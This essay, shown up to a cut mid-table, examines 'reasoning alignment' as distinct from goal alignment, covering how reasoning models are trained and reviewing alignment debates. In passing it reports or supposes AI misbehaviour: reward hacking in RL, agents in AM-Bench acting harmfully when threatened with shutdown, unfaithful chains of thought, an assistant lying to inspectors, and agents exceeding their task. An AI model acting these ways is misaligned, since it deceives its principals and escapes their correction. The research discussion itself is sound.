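# Reasoning alignment and goal alignment: does alignment training secure how an AI system reasons?

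## How a reasoning model is trained and how it reaches a decision

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Much of the work concerns goal alignment, which means that a system tries to do what its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, wants done. A goal-aligned system can still decide badly if it weighs the wrong considerations or draws a conclusion that its evidence does not support. If the principal would also accept the reasoning between goal and decision as sound, the system has what can be called "reasoning alignment", though the term is not settled. Judging whether today's systems have this property requires knowing how developers train them.

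### Predicting text

The systems in question run on language models, which are programs that take in text and compute, for every token in their vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A token is a word or a piece of one. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, gives the example of a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which, if well trained, should give "jumps" the highest probability after "The quick brown fox". Software then draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The draw usually involves chance, so the same question can produce different answers, and several training methods depend on this variation.

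A neural network computes the probabilities. It is a large web of simple computing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. In pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage, a training program goes through text, compares the model's prediction at each point with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The K2 Team, a university group that publishes its full training recipe, pretrained the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) on 15.1 trillion tokens. The text included web pages, code, mathematics and scientific literature, and much of it was synthetic. Pretraining a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*.

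Next-token prediction produces a base model, which has picked up a great deal of knowledge but only continues text. Given a question, it may add more questions, as Patel notes, because its training data includes lists of questions. It may also make up plausible names and facts. The training data contains both careful proofs and weak excuses, and the model is trained to predict both.

### Writing before answering

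Current models write out text as they work towards an answer or action. This text is called a chain of thought, and a model trained to produce a long one is called a reasoning model. Bengio and colleagues compare a reasoning model with one that answers at once, using a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The model that answered at once said a sugar cube, then justified its answer by saying that the cube, though white, looks dark in a cup of coffee. The reasoning model went through the riddle line by line, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chose coffee beans.

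The basic mechanism stays the same. Each token of the chain of thought goes back into the input, so the final answer depends on a longer text that includes intermediate results and rejected candidates. Producing this text takes computing time, and developers offer a choice of how much to use. The model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has three settings, the lowest of which produces no written thinking. The network can also do some of the work without writing it down. In the essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki reports that improvements in pretraining have made models much smarter even when they write no reasoning down.

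### Learning from examples

Post-training loosely refers to everything developers do to a model's weights after the main pretraining runs. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the dominant recipe as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same procedure as pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token and its weights are adjusted, but the text consists of worked examples. These pair questions with good answers, and special tokens mark where the user's part ends and the model's begins. Some examples show a refusal of a dangerous request. After enough examples, the most probable continuation of a question is an answer. For a reasoning model, each example has three parts, which *Native Reasoning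 Models* (2026) lists as a question, an expert's reasoning and a final answer.

Good examples are expensive to write. One option is to have the model generate several answers to the same question and fine-tune it on the best one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, that DeepSeek trained without fine-tuning it on examples first. R1-Zero became good at mathematics, but its chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek started with several thousand examples of readable, conversational thinking.

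### Learning from scores

In reinforcement learning, the model generates an answer without an example to copy. A scoring procedure gives the answer a numerical reward, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward answers more probable and low-reward answers less probable. In DeepSeek's version, the model generated sixteen responses to each question. The program then made responses with rewards above the average of the sixteen more probable and those with rewards below it less probable.

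On its own, this process can move a model far from sensible language, towards whatever text happens to score well. Developers therefore often reduce the reward by a penalty for drift. The program keeps a frozen copy of the model from before the training and compares the probabilities that the two versions give to the same text. The penalty grows as these probabilities diverge, so a change in behaviour improves the model's net score only if it raises the reward by more than it raises the penalty. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the company replaced the frozen copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift without permanently holding the model near its starting point.

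Much of what people ask for, such as advice or a letter to a landlord, has no answer key, so the reward has to come from somebody's preferences. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, mentions crowd workers whose tasks include selecting preferences. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, on such choices to predict which answer a person would prefer and express this as a score. Its scores then replace human judgments, since people couldn't rate every answer that a training run produces.

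An AI system can also make the choices. To train the reward model for helpfulness in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek had an earlier model judge each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order. It then averaged the verdicts and kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. The company has since dropped reward models that output only a number. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the model under training also acts as the judge and grades responses using a rubric, a written list of criteria. A model can learn to raise its score from a learned judge without giving better answers, which developers call reward hacking. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because longer use seemed to cause reward hacking.

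In mathematics and programming, a simple program can score the model by comparing its final answer with the known solution or running its code against a set of tests. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero using only these scores and an equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the prescribed format. During training, its success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer, and it began to recheck steps and try alternative solutions, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of either. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this kind of training as the preferred way to bring out reasoning in language models, and notes that it has spread to tasks where a grader with a rubric replaces the exact check.

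In the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) distinguishes the training methods by what they teach. In this account, worked examples teach form, a learned judge teaches taste, and a checking program teaches judgment, though "judgment" is a debatable term for what the program teaches.

Developers don't always follow the standard order of training stages. R1 went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning twice. For *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek used both methods to train separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to match the outputs of more than ten of them. The K2 Team reversed the order for its largest model. It first used reinforcement learning in five separate domains, then merged the five resulting sets of weights, and finally trained the merged model on worked examples to fill the remaining gaps.

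### Prompts and written principles

Developers can also steer a model after training with a system prompt, which is text they place before the conversation, often out of the user's sight. The prompt is additional input and does not change the model's weights. At its highest setting, DeepSeek-V4 receives a system prompt that begins "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted" and includes an instruction to write out every intermediate step and rejected hypothesis. In tests on its own chat site, Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests.

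A specification or constitution is a longer document that sets out how a company's models should behave across a wide range of situations. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists largely of direct instructions to the model, including rules for whose instructions take priority when those of OpenAI, a developer and a user conflict. Users and developers cannot override its hard rules, but they can change defaults such as the tone of an answer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it describes the behaviour OpenAI wants and leaves open how to produce it.

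Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is more than 35,000 tokens long, over ten times the length of the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). It is used mainly during training. According to Anthropic's announcement post, also titled *Claude's new constitution*, Claude models use the document to write practice conversations and rank possible responses, and Anthropic can train later models on both. The principles therefore affect the weights through the routes already described, as examples to imitate or as scores. Pachocki describes scoring as a core part of how companies make modern assistants, with a grader, usually another AI, checking a model's actions against a specification or constitution to determine the reward.

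Both companies want good reasoning as well as good conduct. Anthropic hopes Claude will reason with nuance when it weighs values against each other, and OpenAI expects trust in more autonomous systems to depend increasingly on how well they reason about human values in context. Neither claims that its models already meet the standards in its document. One cause OpenAI lists for such shortfalls is that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then go wrong in situations unlike those it trained on.

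### Acting over many steps

An agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as writing text. When the language model writes a request to use a tool, such as a web search or a command on a computer, the software around it carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The model then writes more chain of thought and takes another action, and the loop repeats until the task ends. Pachocki describes present agents as operating computers, working with people and with each other, and carrying out research projects. An agent's decision is any one of its actions, such as a search, a change to a file or a message to a customer. It depends on the weights, the system prompt, the task, and everything the model has written and received so far.

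Developers choose how much of a model's earlier reasoning stays in its context. In ordinary chat, the software around DeepSeek-V4 discards the old chain of thought when the user sends a new message. In conversations that involve tools, it keeps the whole chain of thought so that the model does not have to rebuild its understanding of the problem each time. But a poor assumption made at the third step can then remain in the context at the thirtieth, when much of the later reasoning depends on it.

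Developers train agents much as they train models that answer questions. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team had its models work in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer), with a search engine or with a simulated user. A verifier scored each task's outcome, and training made the successful behaviour more likely.

A good score can have more than one explanation, however. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a computer game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. As long as the coin stayed there, running to the right earned the same score as seeking the coin.

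The coffee bean riddle is a smaller example of the same thing. The reasoning model's answer was correct, but one line of its chain of thought was faulty. It counted the fact that neither a pencil nor a candle has to be up high or drowned as a point in their favour, when under the riddle's terms this is a reason against both. A developer could use this response as a fine-tuning example, have a reward model score it, or have a program check it against the solution. Which of these stages take the faulty line into account, and which use only the answer "coffee beans"?

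## What reasoning alignment is, and what it is not

The model that solved the coffee bean riddle was trying to find the right answer, and it had the relevant facts about pencils and candles. It went wrong in what it concluded from them. To locate mistakes like this one, it helps to split a decision into four parts:

- The goal is what the system is trying to achieve.
- The beliefs are what it takes to be true, including how probable it considers different outcomes.
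- The decision criteria are the considerations it counts for or against an option, and the weight it gives each.
- The inference is the step, or series of steps, from all of these to a conclusion.

Goal alignment concerns only an AI system's goal. Reasoning alignment requires that the principal would accept the system's beliefs, decision criteria and inferences as sound if they checked them against the evidence, whether or not anyone has time to check. Reasoning is sound if the evidence supports its premises and its steps justify its conclusion. Acceptance without checking is not enough, because a busy manager may welcome a bad argument that saves trouble.

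### The hazard report

Suppose a company has an AI assistant watch over a warehouse. The assistant notices that a storage rack may be coming loose and has to decide whether to report it. The company wants a report whenever the probability of an accident (*p*) times the resulting loss (*L*) exceeds the cost of reporting (*c*), which includes an inspector's time and some interrupted work:

*p* × *L* > *c*

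Records of similar racks support a probability of 0.15. The loss would be 100 units, compared with 10 for a report. The expected loss from staying silent is therefore 15 units. The assistant should report, because staying silent would leave the company 5 units worse off on average.

One faulty assistant has the same records but puts the probability at 0.08, so it gets an expected loss of 8 and stays silent. Another accepts the probability of 0.15 but values the loss at 50, so it gets 7.5 and also stays silent. A manager who sees only that no report arrived can't tell the first assistant's wrong belief from the second's wrong value, yet they need different corrections. If an engineer's measurement confirms the 0.15 and both assistants accept it, only the first will report. They also differ on a rack where the loss is 130. An assistant that still puts the probability at 0.08 gets 10.4 and reports,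 while one that still halves every loss gets 9.75 and doesn't.

An assistant can also have every number right and draw a bad inference. It might argue that an accident with a probability of 0.15 probably won't happen, so there is nothing to report. The premise is true, but under the company's rule an accident can be worth reporting even if it is unlikely. Decision criteria can also fail by including something irrelevant. An assistant that has already spent 8 units on shifting the rack's load might add them to the cost of a report and compare 15 with 18, even though those units are gone whether or not it reports.

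The outcome doesn't determine whether the reasoning was sound. No accident follows in 85 of 100 cases like this one, and the report is still justified in those cases. If the only available sensor had an undetectable fault and its readings supported a probability of 0.08, staying silent would be a mistake, but the company couldn't blame it on the assistant's reasoning. An assistant can also reach the right decision through errors that cancel out. If it estimates the probability at 0.30 and the loss at 50, it gets an expected loss of 15 and reports the rack, even though both estimates are wrong.

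The wrong value is the hardest of these errors to classify, because a weight can be part of the decision criteria or part of the goal. Suppose the assistant counts the loss as 50, and the company tells it that the loss should count as 100. If the assistant switches to 100, it was pursuing the company's goal with the wrong weight. If it understands the correction but keeps using 50, it is pursuing a different goal from the company's.

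A criterion can also turn into a goal. A short list of open hazards is normally a sign of a safe warehouse, but an assistant could come to value the short list for itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, construct a simple example in which a reward function slightly confuses instrumental goals, which are worth reaching for what they lead to, with terminal goals, which are worth reaching for themselves. A system that optimises this reward performs badly by the true reward. A small error in the weights can therefore have a large effect, though the result holds for environments with particular properties and doesn't mean that every small confusion is disastrous.

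### Right and wrong goals, sound and unsound reasoning

The table below shows the combinations of the two conditions, with the short list as the wrong goal. In the lower row, "sound" means only that the assistant's beliefs and reasoning steps support its choice, given its goal.

| | Reasoning sound | Reasoning unsound |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal right:** prevent losses to the company | Puts the probability at 0.15, compares 15 with 10, and reports | Puts the probability at 0.08 against the evidence, compares 8 with 10, and stays silent |
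| **Goal wrong:** keep the list of open hazards short | Works out correctly that a report would add an entry, and stays silent | Believes without evidence that a new report will clear older entries, and reports |

In each row and each column, one assistant reports and the other stays silent, so an assistant's behaviour in a single case is not enough to determine its goal or how well it reasons. The assistant at the bottom right does what the company wants because its bad goal and bad belief happen to cancel each other out.

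The table simplifies by treating goals and reasoning as independent. An assistant has to reason from instructions and examples to work out what its principal wants, and it can arrive at the wrong goal.

In *AM-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make a similar separation. They placed ten models in 35 simulated workplace scenarios, each with a threat to the agent, such as a scheduled shutdown, and an opportunity to respond harmfully. An AI judge scored the agent's chain of thought separately from its behaviour. The judge checked whether the agent noticed the threat, noticed the opportunity, recognised that using it would be inappropriate, and explicitly justified its choice. If all four are present and the agent still does harm, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a failure of values. If only some are present, they see a possible gap in capability or a chain of thought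 that does not reflect the real reasoning.

These scores correspond only loosely to the columns of the table. An agent that notices everything but justifies its choice with a poor argument would still get the top score for reasoning. Some models also acted harmfully without writing anything that showed they understood the situation, so their text alone is not enough to place them in a row.

### Other uses of the term

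In safety training research, phrases similar to "reasoning alignment" refer to methods that make a model reason about whether a request is harmful before it answers. *AlphaAlign* (2025) defines "reasoning-based safety alignment" this way and also calls such methods "reasoning alignments". *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces the use of this approach in reasoning models to deliberative alignment, which trains a model on selected chains of thought.

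*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example. A strong model first writes responses to harmful requests. Each response contains reasoning that assesses the request and explains why the intent is malicious, and an answer that refuses and offers a safe alternative. The model being trained is fine-tuned on these responses, then trained with reinforcement learning, with another model as the judge. The judge gives separate scores for assessing safety in the reasoning, keeping harmful content out of both the reasoning and the answer, making the two consistent, and giving useful advice along with the refusal.

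A model that scores perfectly on all of these may reason well about harmful requests, but whether to refuse is only one kind of decision. Reasoning can also be consistent with the answer without being sound, as it was when the assistant wrote "0.08, so no report" and then sent no report.

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) use "reasoning alignment" to mean a match between the reasons an AI advisor gives and the values of the person it advises. They had 121 people fill in a questionnaire about their values and then read advice on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday or stay home and prepare a work presentation. Each person saw three advisors. One recommended the option the person's values favoured and argued from those values. Another recommended the same option for different reasons, and the third argued from the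 person's values for the opposite option.

When participants chose an advisor to consult, they most often (40% of cases) picked the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite of the option they favoured. This preference weakened when they considered the same advisors for new tasks, and the share who wanted no advisor rose from 12% when the advisor would be consulted to 38% when it would act on their behalf. People evidently care about reasons as well as recommendations. However, Park and colleagues inferred each person's favoured option from the questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the "opposite" advice. An advisor can also appeal to a person's values and still argue badly. For example, it might tell someone who cares most about family that a promotion will pay for the children's future, while ignoring how the new job's hours would affect them.

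*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reasoning misalignment" when a robot's internal plan breaks a norm, for instance when it plans to turn off a building's power outside scheduled maintenance. This definition groups together failures that the four-part split separates. The robot might not care about the people in the building, or it might care about them but have the wrong date for the maintenance.

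*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) comes closest to the meaning of reasoning alignment used here. It covers reward models that give reasons for preferring one answer to another, and it treats good reasons as a training target alongside correct choices. When trained on the choice alone, the models remained about as accurate, but their reasons drifted towards generic remarks such as "Response B is more detailed."

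### Ability, honesty and faithfulness

General ability is what a system can do when a task calls for it, whereas reasoning alignment concerns the beliefs, criteria and inferences it uses when it decides. The first faulty assistant might arrive at 0.15 if given the warehouse records as an exam question, and might still use 0.08 on the job. Reasoning alignment does require some ability, since an assistant that can't multiply can't apply the company's rule.

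Research on safety training provides some evidence that a model can reason well and still be poorly aligned. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) compares its own safety-trained models with Phi-4-Reasoning and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, which do well on standard reasoning benchmarks, and finds that the Phi models do significantly worse on safety tasks. Safety training can also make a model worse at reasoning. Sun and colleagues call the resulting drop in its average score on harmless mathematics, coding and logic problems a "safety tax". To avoid this drop, their method compares the weight changes that would improve safety with those that would improve reasoning. Where the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning. Both papers measure safety by how models handle harmful requests, so they are only indirect evidence about whether capable models make sound decisions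 in general.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) is more direct, because it compares the values models state with the values they act on in their responses. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the two matched at a rate of 0.451 when the model answered at once and 0.422 when it reasoned first. The drop is small and GPT-4o is an old model, but the low rate in both conditions is more interesting. A model may name a consideration, and even endorse it, without giving it the corresponding weight in a decision. The warehouse company therefore can't verify the second assistant's decision criteria just by asking how much it thinks an accident would matter.

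Honesty concerns what a system tells others. The assistant that believes its estimate of 0.08, and gives that number when the company asks, is honest but has reasoned badly. Another assistant might estimate 0.15, reason soundly to the correct decision to report, and then lie to the inspectors, telling them 0.40 so that they hurry.

A chain of thought is faithful when it matches the operative reasoning, the computation that determines the decision. If an assistant writes that 0.08 times 100 is less than 10, and stays silent because of this calculation, its chain of thought is faithful but its reasoning is unsound. Another assistant might write out the correct calculation with 0.15 but report the matter out of a habit of reporting anything that involves racks. This unfaithful chain of thought would pass an inspection, but the principal would have approved an argument that played no part in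 the decision. Sinha and colleagues include such cases under "reasoning-action misalignment", where a robot may do the right thing for the wrong internal reasons.

People have the same difficulty with their own judgments. *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’* points out that it is easier to find somebody suspicious than to explain, or even know, why, and that the reasons people give afterwards are often not the real ones. An intuition can be reliable even if the person who has it explains it badly. The essay is mainly concerned with a period when AI systems have better intuitions than people on important new topics, but not yet so much better that people would want to trust them blindly. People would then need accurate accounts of how the systems reached their views, which good judgment alone would not provide.

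Reasoning alignment is a condition on the reasoning a system actually uses. Experiments are needed to determine how much a chain of thought reveals about that reasoning. Unless the chain of thought is at least partly faithful, a principal who reads it is not checking the reasoning to which the condition applies.

### Earlier divisions of the problem

The idea that an AI needs more than a good goal is older than today's language models. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed four components that the designers of a highly capable AI would have to choose. Goal content is what the AI should pursue. Decision theory is how it selects an action, given its goals and beliefs. Epistemology covers which probabilities it starts from and how its beliefs change with evidence. Ratification concerns whether people review its plans before it carries them out. Bostrom thought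 the choice of decision theory and epistemology could matter as much as the choice of goal.

Goal content and epistemology closely match the goal and the beliefs in the four-part split, and decision theory covers much of the rest. Ratification is a check on the result, and Bostrom suggested that a separate AI could help by describing what the main one would do. Such a review could catch a harmful plan without uncovering the bad reasoning behind it. It could also approve a good plan the AI had reached by luck, such as the report from the assistant with two wrong numbers.

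*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses a similar division to organize a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI that exceeds human intelligence. It separates the problem of specifying beneficial goals from the problem of building an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals people give it. Solving the second problem requires knowing how to design agents that "reason well" even in situations their programmers never imagined. The third problem is making an agent tolerate human error and cooperate when programmers correct its design. Soares and Fallenstein call a system aligned only if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", so a system that has good goals but reasons unreliably does not meet their standard.

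Their work on reliable agents has four topics:

- **Realistic world-models.** An agent has to learn about a world that contains the agent itself. The classic mathematical account of learning from data, published by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, leaves this out, because it treats the learner as separate from what it observes.
- **Decision theory.** This is the study of ideal procedures for making decisions.
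- **Logical uncertainty.** Real agents can't work out everything that follows from what they know, so they need a reliable way to reason with limited powers of deduction.
- **Vingean reflection.** An agent may need to reason about agents more intelligent than itself, for example a successor that it is helping to build.

Soares and Fallenstein argued that people should understand these matters before they hand them to machines. Someone who knows probability theory can ask an AI for better ways to approximate it, but someone with no such theory would find it much harder to ask for good ways of revising their confidence in claims. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was less worried, and argued that people could build human-level AI without first sorting out decision theory.

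The agenda also describes a problem that involves both goals and beliefs. Suppose an agent's goal is to produce diamond, which its designers have defined as a certain arrangement of atoms. If the agent models the world using quantum physics, it has to work out which parts of that model correspond to atoms in that arrangement. A mistake would lead it to pursue the wrong thing even though its designers had stated the goal correctly. A warehouse assistant told to report hazards faces a milder version of this problem when it decides what counts as a hazard.

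This agenda sets a much more demanding standard than reasoning alignment does. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal account of ideal reasoning that could justify confidence in a superintelligent system. The warehouse company can accept an estimate of 0.15 from past records without any theory of ideal belief. They also assumed that people would design the agent's reasoning, whereas a language model's reasoning comes from training, and nobody writes down its rules for weighing evidence.

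Pachocki drew a more recent distinction in September 2026, starting from trained models. In this account, goal alignment is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given, which includes respecting the order of priority among instructions and trying to understand what people want. Value alignment, which includes honesty and integrity, is the ability to hold high-level principles and generalise from them, so that the system acts "reasonably" when its objectives are unclear or conflict, or when it meets unfamiliar or hostile situations. Pachocki considers value alignment more important in the long term, but calls the boundary blurry because anyone who truly cares about a goal has to infer the intentions and values behind it.

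Pachocki cites an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as an example of a failure to generalise. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of the values they had learned elsewhere.

Reasoning has no category of its own in this scheme. An assistant that values the loss at 50 might have misunderstood the company's goal, or it might hold a poor principle about how much accidents matter, so its error could belong to either category. The assistant that says 0.08 is harder to classify. It is trying to accomplish the goal set before it, and its principles may be excellent. It lacks value alignment only if acting "reasonably" includes believing what the evidence supports, and Pachocki does not say whether it does. Under Christiano's definition, in which alignment concerns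 only what a system is trying to do, the 0.08 is not an alignment failure.

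## Is faulty reasoning a failure of alignment, of competence or of goals?

The assistant that settled on 0.08 against the evidence may want exactly what the company wants, and the company would still have to correct it. The case for treating errors like this as a separate target of alignment has four premises:

1. A goal does not fix a decision. What a system does also depends on its beliefs, decision criteria and inferences.
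2. A system can hold the right goal and reason unsoundly.
3. Training selects mainly on results, so it constrains reasoning only as far as the reasoning affects them.
4. Growing ability does not remove the flaws where results are hard to check.

If all four are true, goal alignment does not secure reasoning.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to show that a right goal doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. A sceptic could accept this but see no cause for concern, since a right goal doesn't guarantee correct arithmetic either, and people don't treat arithmetic as a separate alignment problem. Premises 3 and 4 give the reason to care. If they are true, ordinary training may not fix the reasoning as a by-product, and waiting for a better model may not help. We need experimental evidence about trained models to test premises 3 and 4, but we can test premises 1 and 2 by argument alone.

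### From goal to decision

Economists study what happens when one party, the principal, delegates decisions to another, the agent. LaCroix (2026) applies their framework to AI in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. Even if the two parties have identical incentives, the agent can act against the principal's wishes because the two know different things. Delegation can therefore fail without a conflict of goals, which supports premise 1.

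This doesn't quite establish premise 2. LaCroix sorts the sources of misalignment into objectives, information, and whose interests count. The information category mostly concerns how well people can observe and verify what a system does. Standard economic models also assume that the agent reasons well from what it knows, so an agent with the same goal and facts as its principal should cause no trouble. But the warehouse assistant that dismissed an accident as improbable had the company's goal and numbers, and still drew a bad inference.

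Bad results don't prove bad reasoning, and Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, makes the same point about alignment. If an AI had invented the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, in 2000, and transformers later did severe harm, judging the AI by consequences would make it misaligned in retrospect. Großmann prefers negligence law's approach, which judges an act by what people could have known at the time, and this approach also suits reasoning.

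Großmann also cites a proposal for "cognitive alignment", in which an AI system reasons similarly to a person as well as predicting the person's choices. This is close to reasoning alignment but has a different standard. A system that copied a manager's reasoning would also copy the manager's blind spots, some of which the manager might reject on inspection.

### The competence objection

One could accept both premises but deny that unsound reasoning has anything to do with alignment. This view rests on the definition in Christiano's (2018) *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, by which an AI *A* is aligned with its operator *H* if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The definition concerns motives, so an aligned assistant can misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or fail to realise that *H* would mind it. It can even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.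 More knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

Suppose the AI thinks *H* likes apples and goes out to buy some, but *H* prefers oranges. The AI is trying to do what *H* wants if "what *H* wants" is read *de dicto*, as whatever fits that description, but not if it is read *de re*, as the actual thing *H* wants, which is oranges. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading, so buying the apples counts as aligned.

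When deciding whether to ask *H* first, the AI should weigh how much the choice matters, how confident it already is, and how annoying the question would be, but it can get this wrong and still be aligned. It can also make moral errors and still be aligned. Christiano thought a broader definition would be defensible, but he preferred the narrow one because the broader one includes problems that seemed to him much less urgent and likely to need different techniques.

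In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah treated the definition as a way to divide the work. Researchers would first build an AI that is trying to do what people want, then make it competent enough to succeed. The older approach was to define the right behaviour and then optimise for it, but even a slight error in defining that behaviour can have very bad results. Shah expected incompetence in a well-motivated system to cause mostly small problems, and thought such a system much less likely to cause human extinction. A person can genuinely try to help someone without knowing the best way to do it, which shows that the right motivation is possible.

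The paper *alignment is not all you need* describes a response common in AI safety circles, that malfunctions "will largely resolve themselves" as systems become more competent. On this view, the belief in 0.08 is one such malfunction, and developers must be careful in the meantime but already have many of the tools they need.

Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, found the division useful but denied that all the urgent problems are about motivation. An AI that sincerely tried to help might produce wrong but extremely persuasive moral arguments, or give people new powers faster than their moral judgment could adapt. Shah replied that a well-motivated AI would easily realise that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they do. Dai thought this would be much easier to realise than to do. Which actions count as irreversible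 or high-impact depends on those values, so an AI that knows little about them can't tell which actions are safe. Even if it wants to be careful, it needs good reasoning to work out how.

Dai also doubted that motivation and competence separate cleanly. An AI that imitates a well-meaning person could have access to an oracle, a superintelligent system that answers questions, and carelessly ask it something that sets it working against people's interests. Shah called this a failure of competence, because the imitation neither wanted nor foresaw the result. Dai replied that the system as a whole was no longer trying to do what its operator wanted. Christiano agreed with Dai that the combined system is not aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such questions. So even if alignment is only about motives, careless reasoning in one part of a system can make the whole system misaligned.

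Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, argued that a well-meaning AI could mistakenly make sophisticated and catastrophic plans. In Kosoy's example, an AI called Alpha takes seriously the hypothesis that it is inside a simulation run by Beta, a malicious superintelligence. In the simulated world the user would approve an irreversible action, so Alpha carries it out. But Alpha is in the real world, where the action is a disaster. Alpha's motive is good, but a flaw in how it assigns probabilities lets Beta control its actions.

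Shah accepted that this was possible in theory but would find it surprising, especially if developers had trained the AI to accept correction. Shah thought that if Alpha could predict that its user would say no, it would be hard to argue that it was trying to do what the user wanted. Kosoy answered that Alpha might not be able to predict this, because it would expect the simulated user to say yes. Shah also saw no argument that such a failure was likely, or that it was more likely than an AI pursuing the wrong goal. Kosoy thought an unlikely risk could still be urgent if the harm would be great and a solution would take a long time to find.

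Shah used an analogy to explain why work on motives should come first. Someone will flip a coin 21 times, and the task is to say whether heads outnumber tails. One machine is easy to build but has a 1% chance of misreporting each flip. Another is perfect but has only a 50% chance of being ready in time. The easy machine identifies the majority correctly about 97% of the time. Relying on the perfect machine, and guessing if it isn't ready, gives the right answer 75% of the time.

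Shah offered this analogy only to illustrate how an easier, imperfect solution can be the better choice. It also assumes that errors are independent, so a single misread flip seldom changes the majority. But a systematic flaw in an AI's beliefs could push many judgments in the same direction, and Beta would be trying to make that happen.

Most of this dispute is about what to work on first. Christiano later regretted the remark about urgency and said that a definition shouldn't be used to set priorities. Without that remark, the definition is compatible with reasoning alignment, which adds a condition but doesn't change the question of motive. The competence objection is right that the assistant with 0.08 need not have a bad motive.

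But an assistant that would work out 0.15 in an exam and uses 0.08 on the job already has the ability it needs, so making it more capable may not help. Premise 4 depends on whether stronger models apply their abilities when nobody can easily check the result, which is an empirical question.

### A wrong goal in disguise

Another objection, to premise 2, is that a system that seems to reason badly may be reasoning well towards a goal it shouldn't have. For example, an assistant whose estimates always come out just low enough that no report is required may have the goal of avoiding reports.

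Kosoy raised a related difficulty with inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which an AI infers what people want from their behaviour. An AI that makes bad assumptions about people may infer an entirely wrong goal. Shah thought such an AI would not be aligned, but admitted that the boundary was fuzzy. The AI that bought apples was also wrong about what its operator wanted, but Christiano counts it as aligned. Kosoy concluded that alignment in this sense depends partly on how an observer interprets the system.

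Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this difficulty into a theorem. They describe an agent as a combination of two things. A reward function, *R*, gives a score to each action in each situation. A planner, *p*, turns the reward function into a policy, *π*, which specifies what the agent does in every situation:

*p*(*R*) = *π*

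The planner corresponds roughly to the agent's reasoning because it contains all the agent's rationality and biases. The reward function corresponds roughly to the agent's goal, but an observer sees only the policy.

Suppose an AI assistant buys office supplies from one of two shops for a principal who wants to spend as little as possible.

| Purchase | Price at Shop X | Price at Shop Y | Assistant buys from |
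|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 4 | 6 | X |
| Ink | 30 | 20 | X |

The assistant saves 2 on the paper and wastes 10 on the ink. At least five combinations of goal and planner explain this:

| Type of assistant | Goal | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken saver | Spend as little as possible | Believes that X is always cheaper, and chooses accordingly |
| Loyal customer | Buy from X | Takes the action with the highest score |
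| Creature of habit | None | Buys from X whatever the goal |
| Self-defeating avoider | Avoid X | Takes the action with the lowest score |
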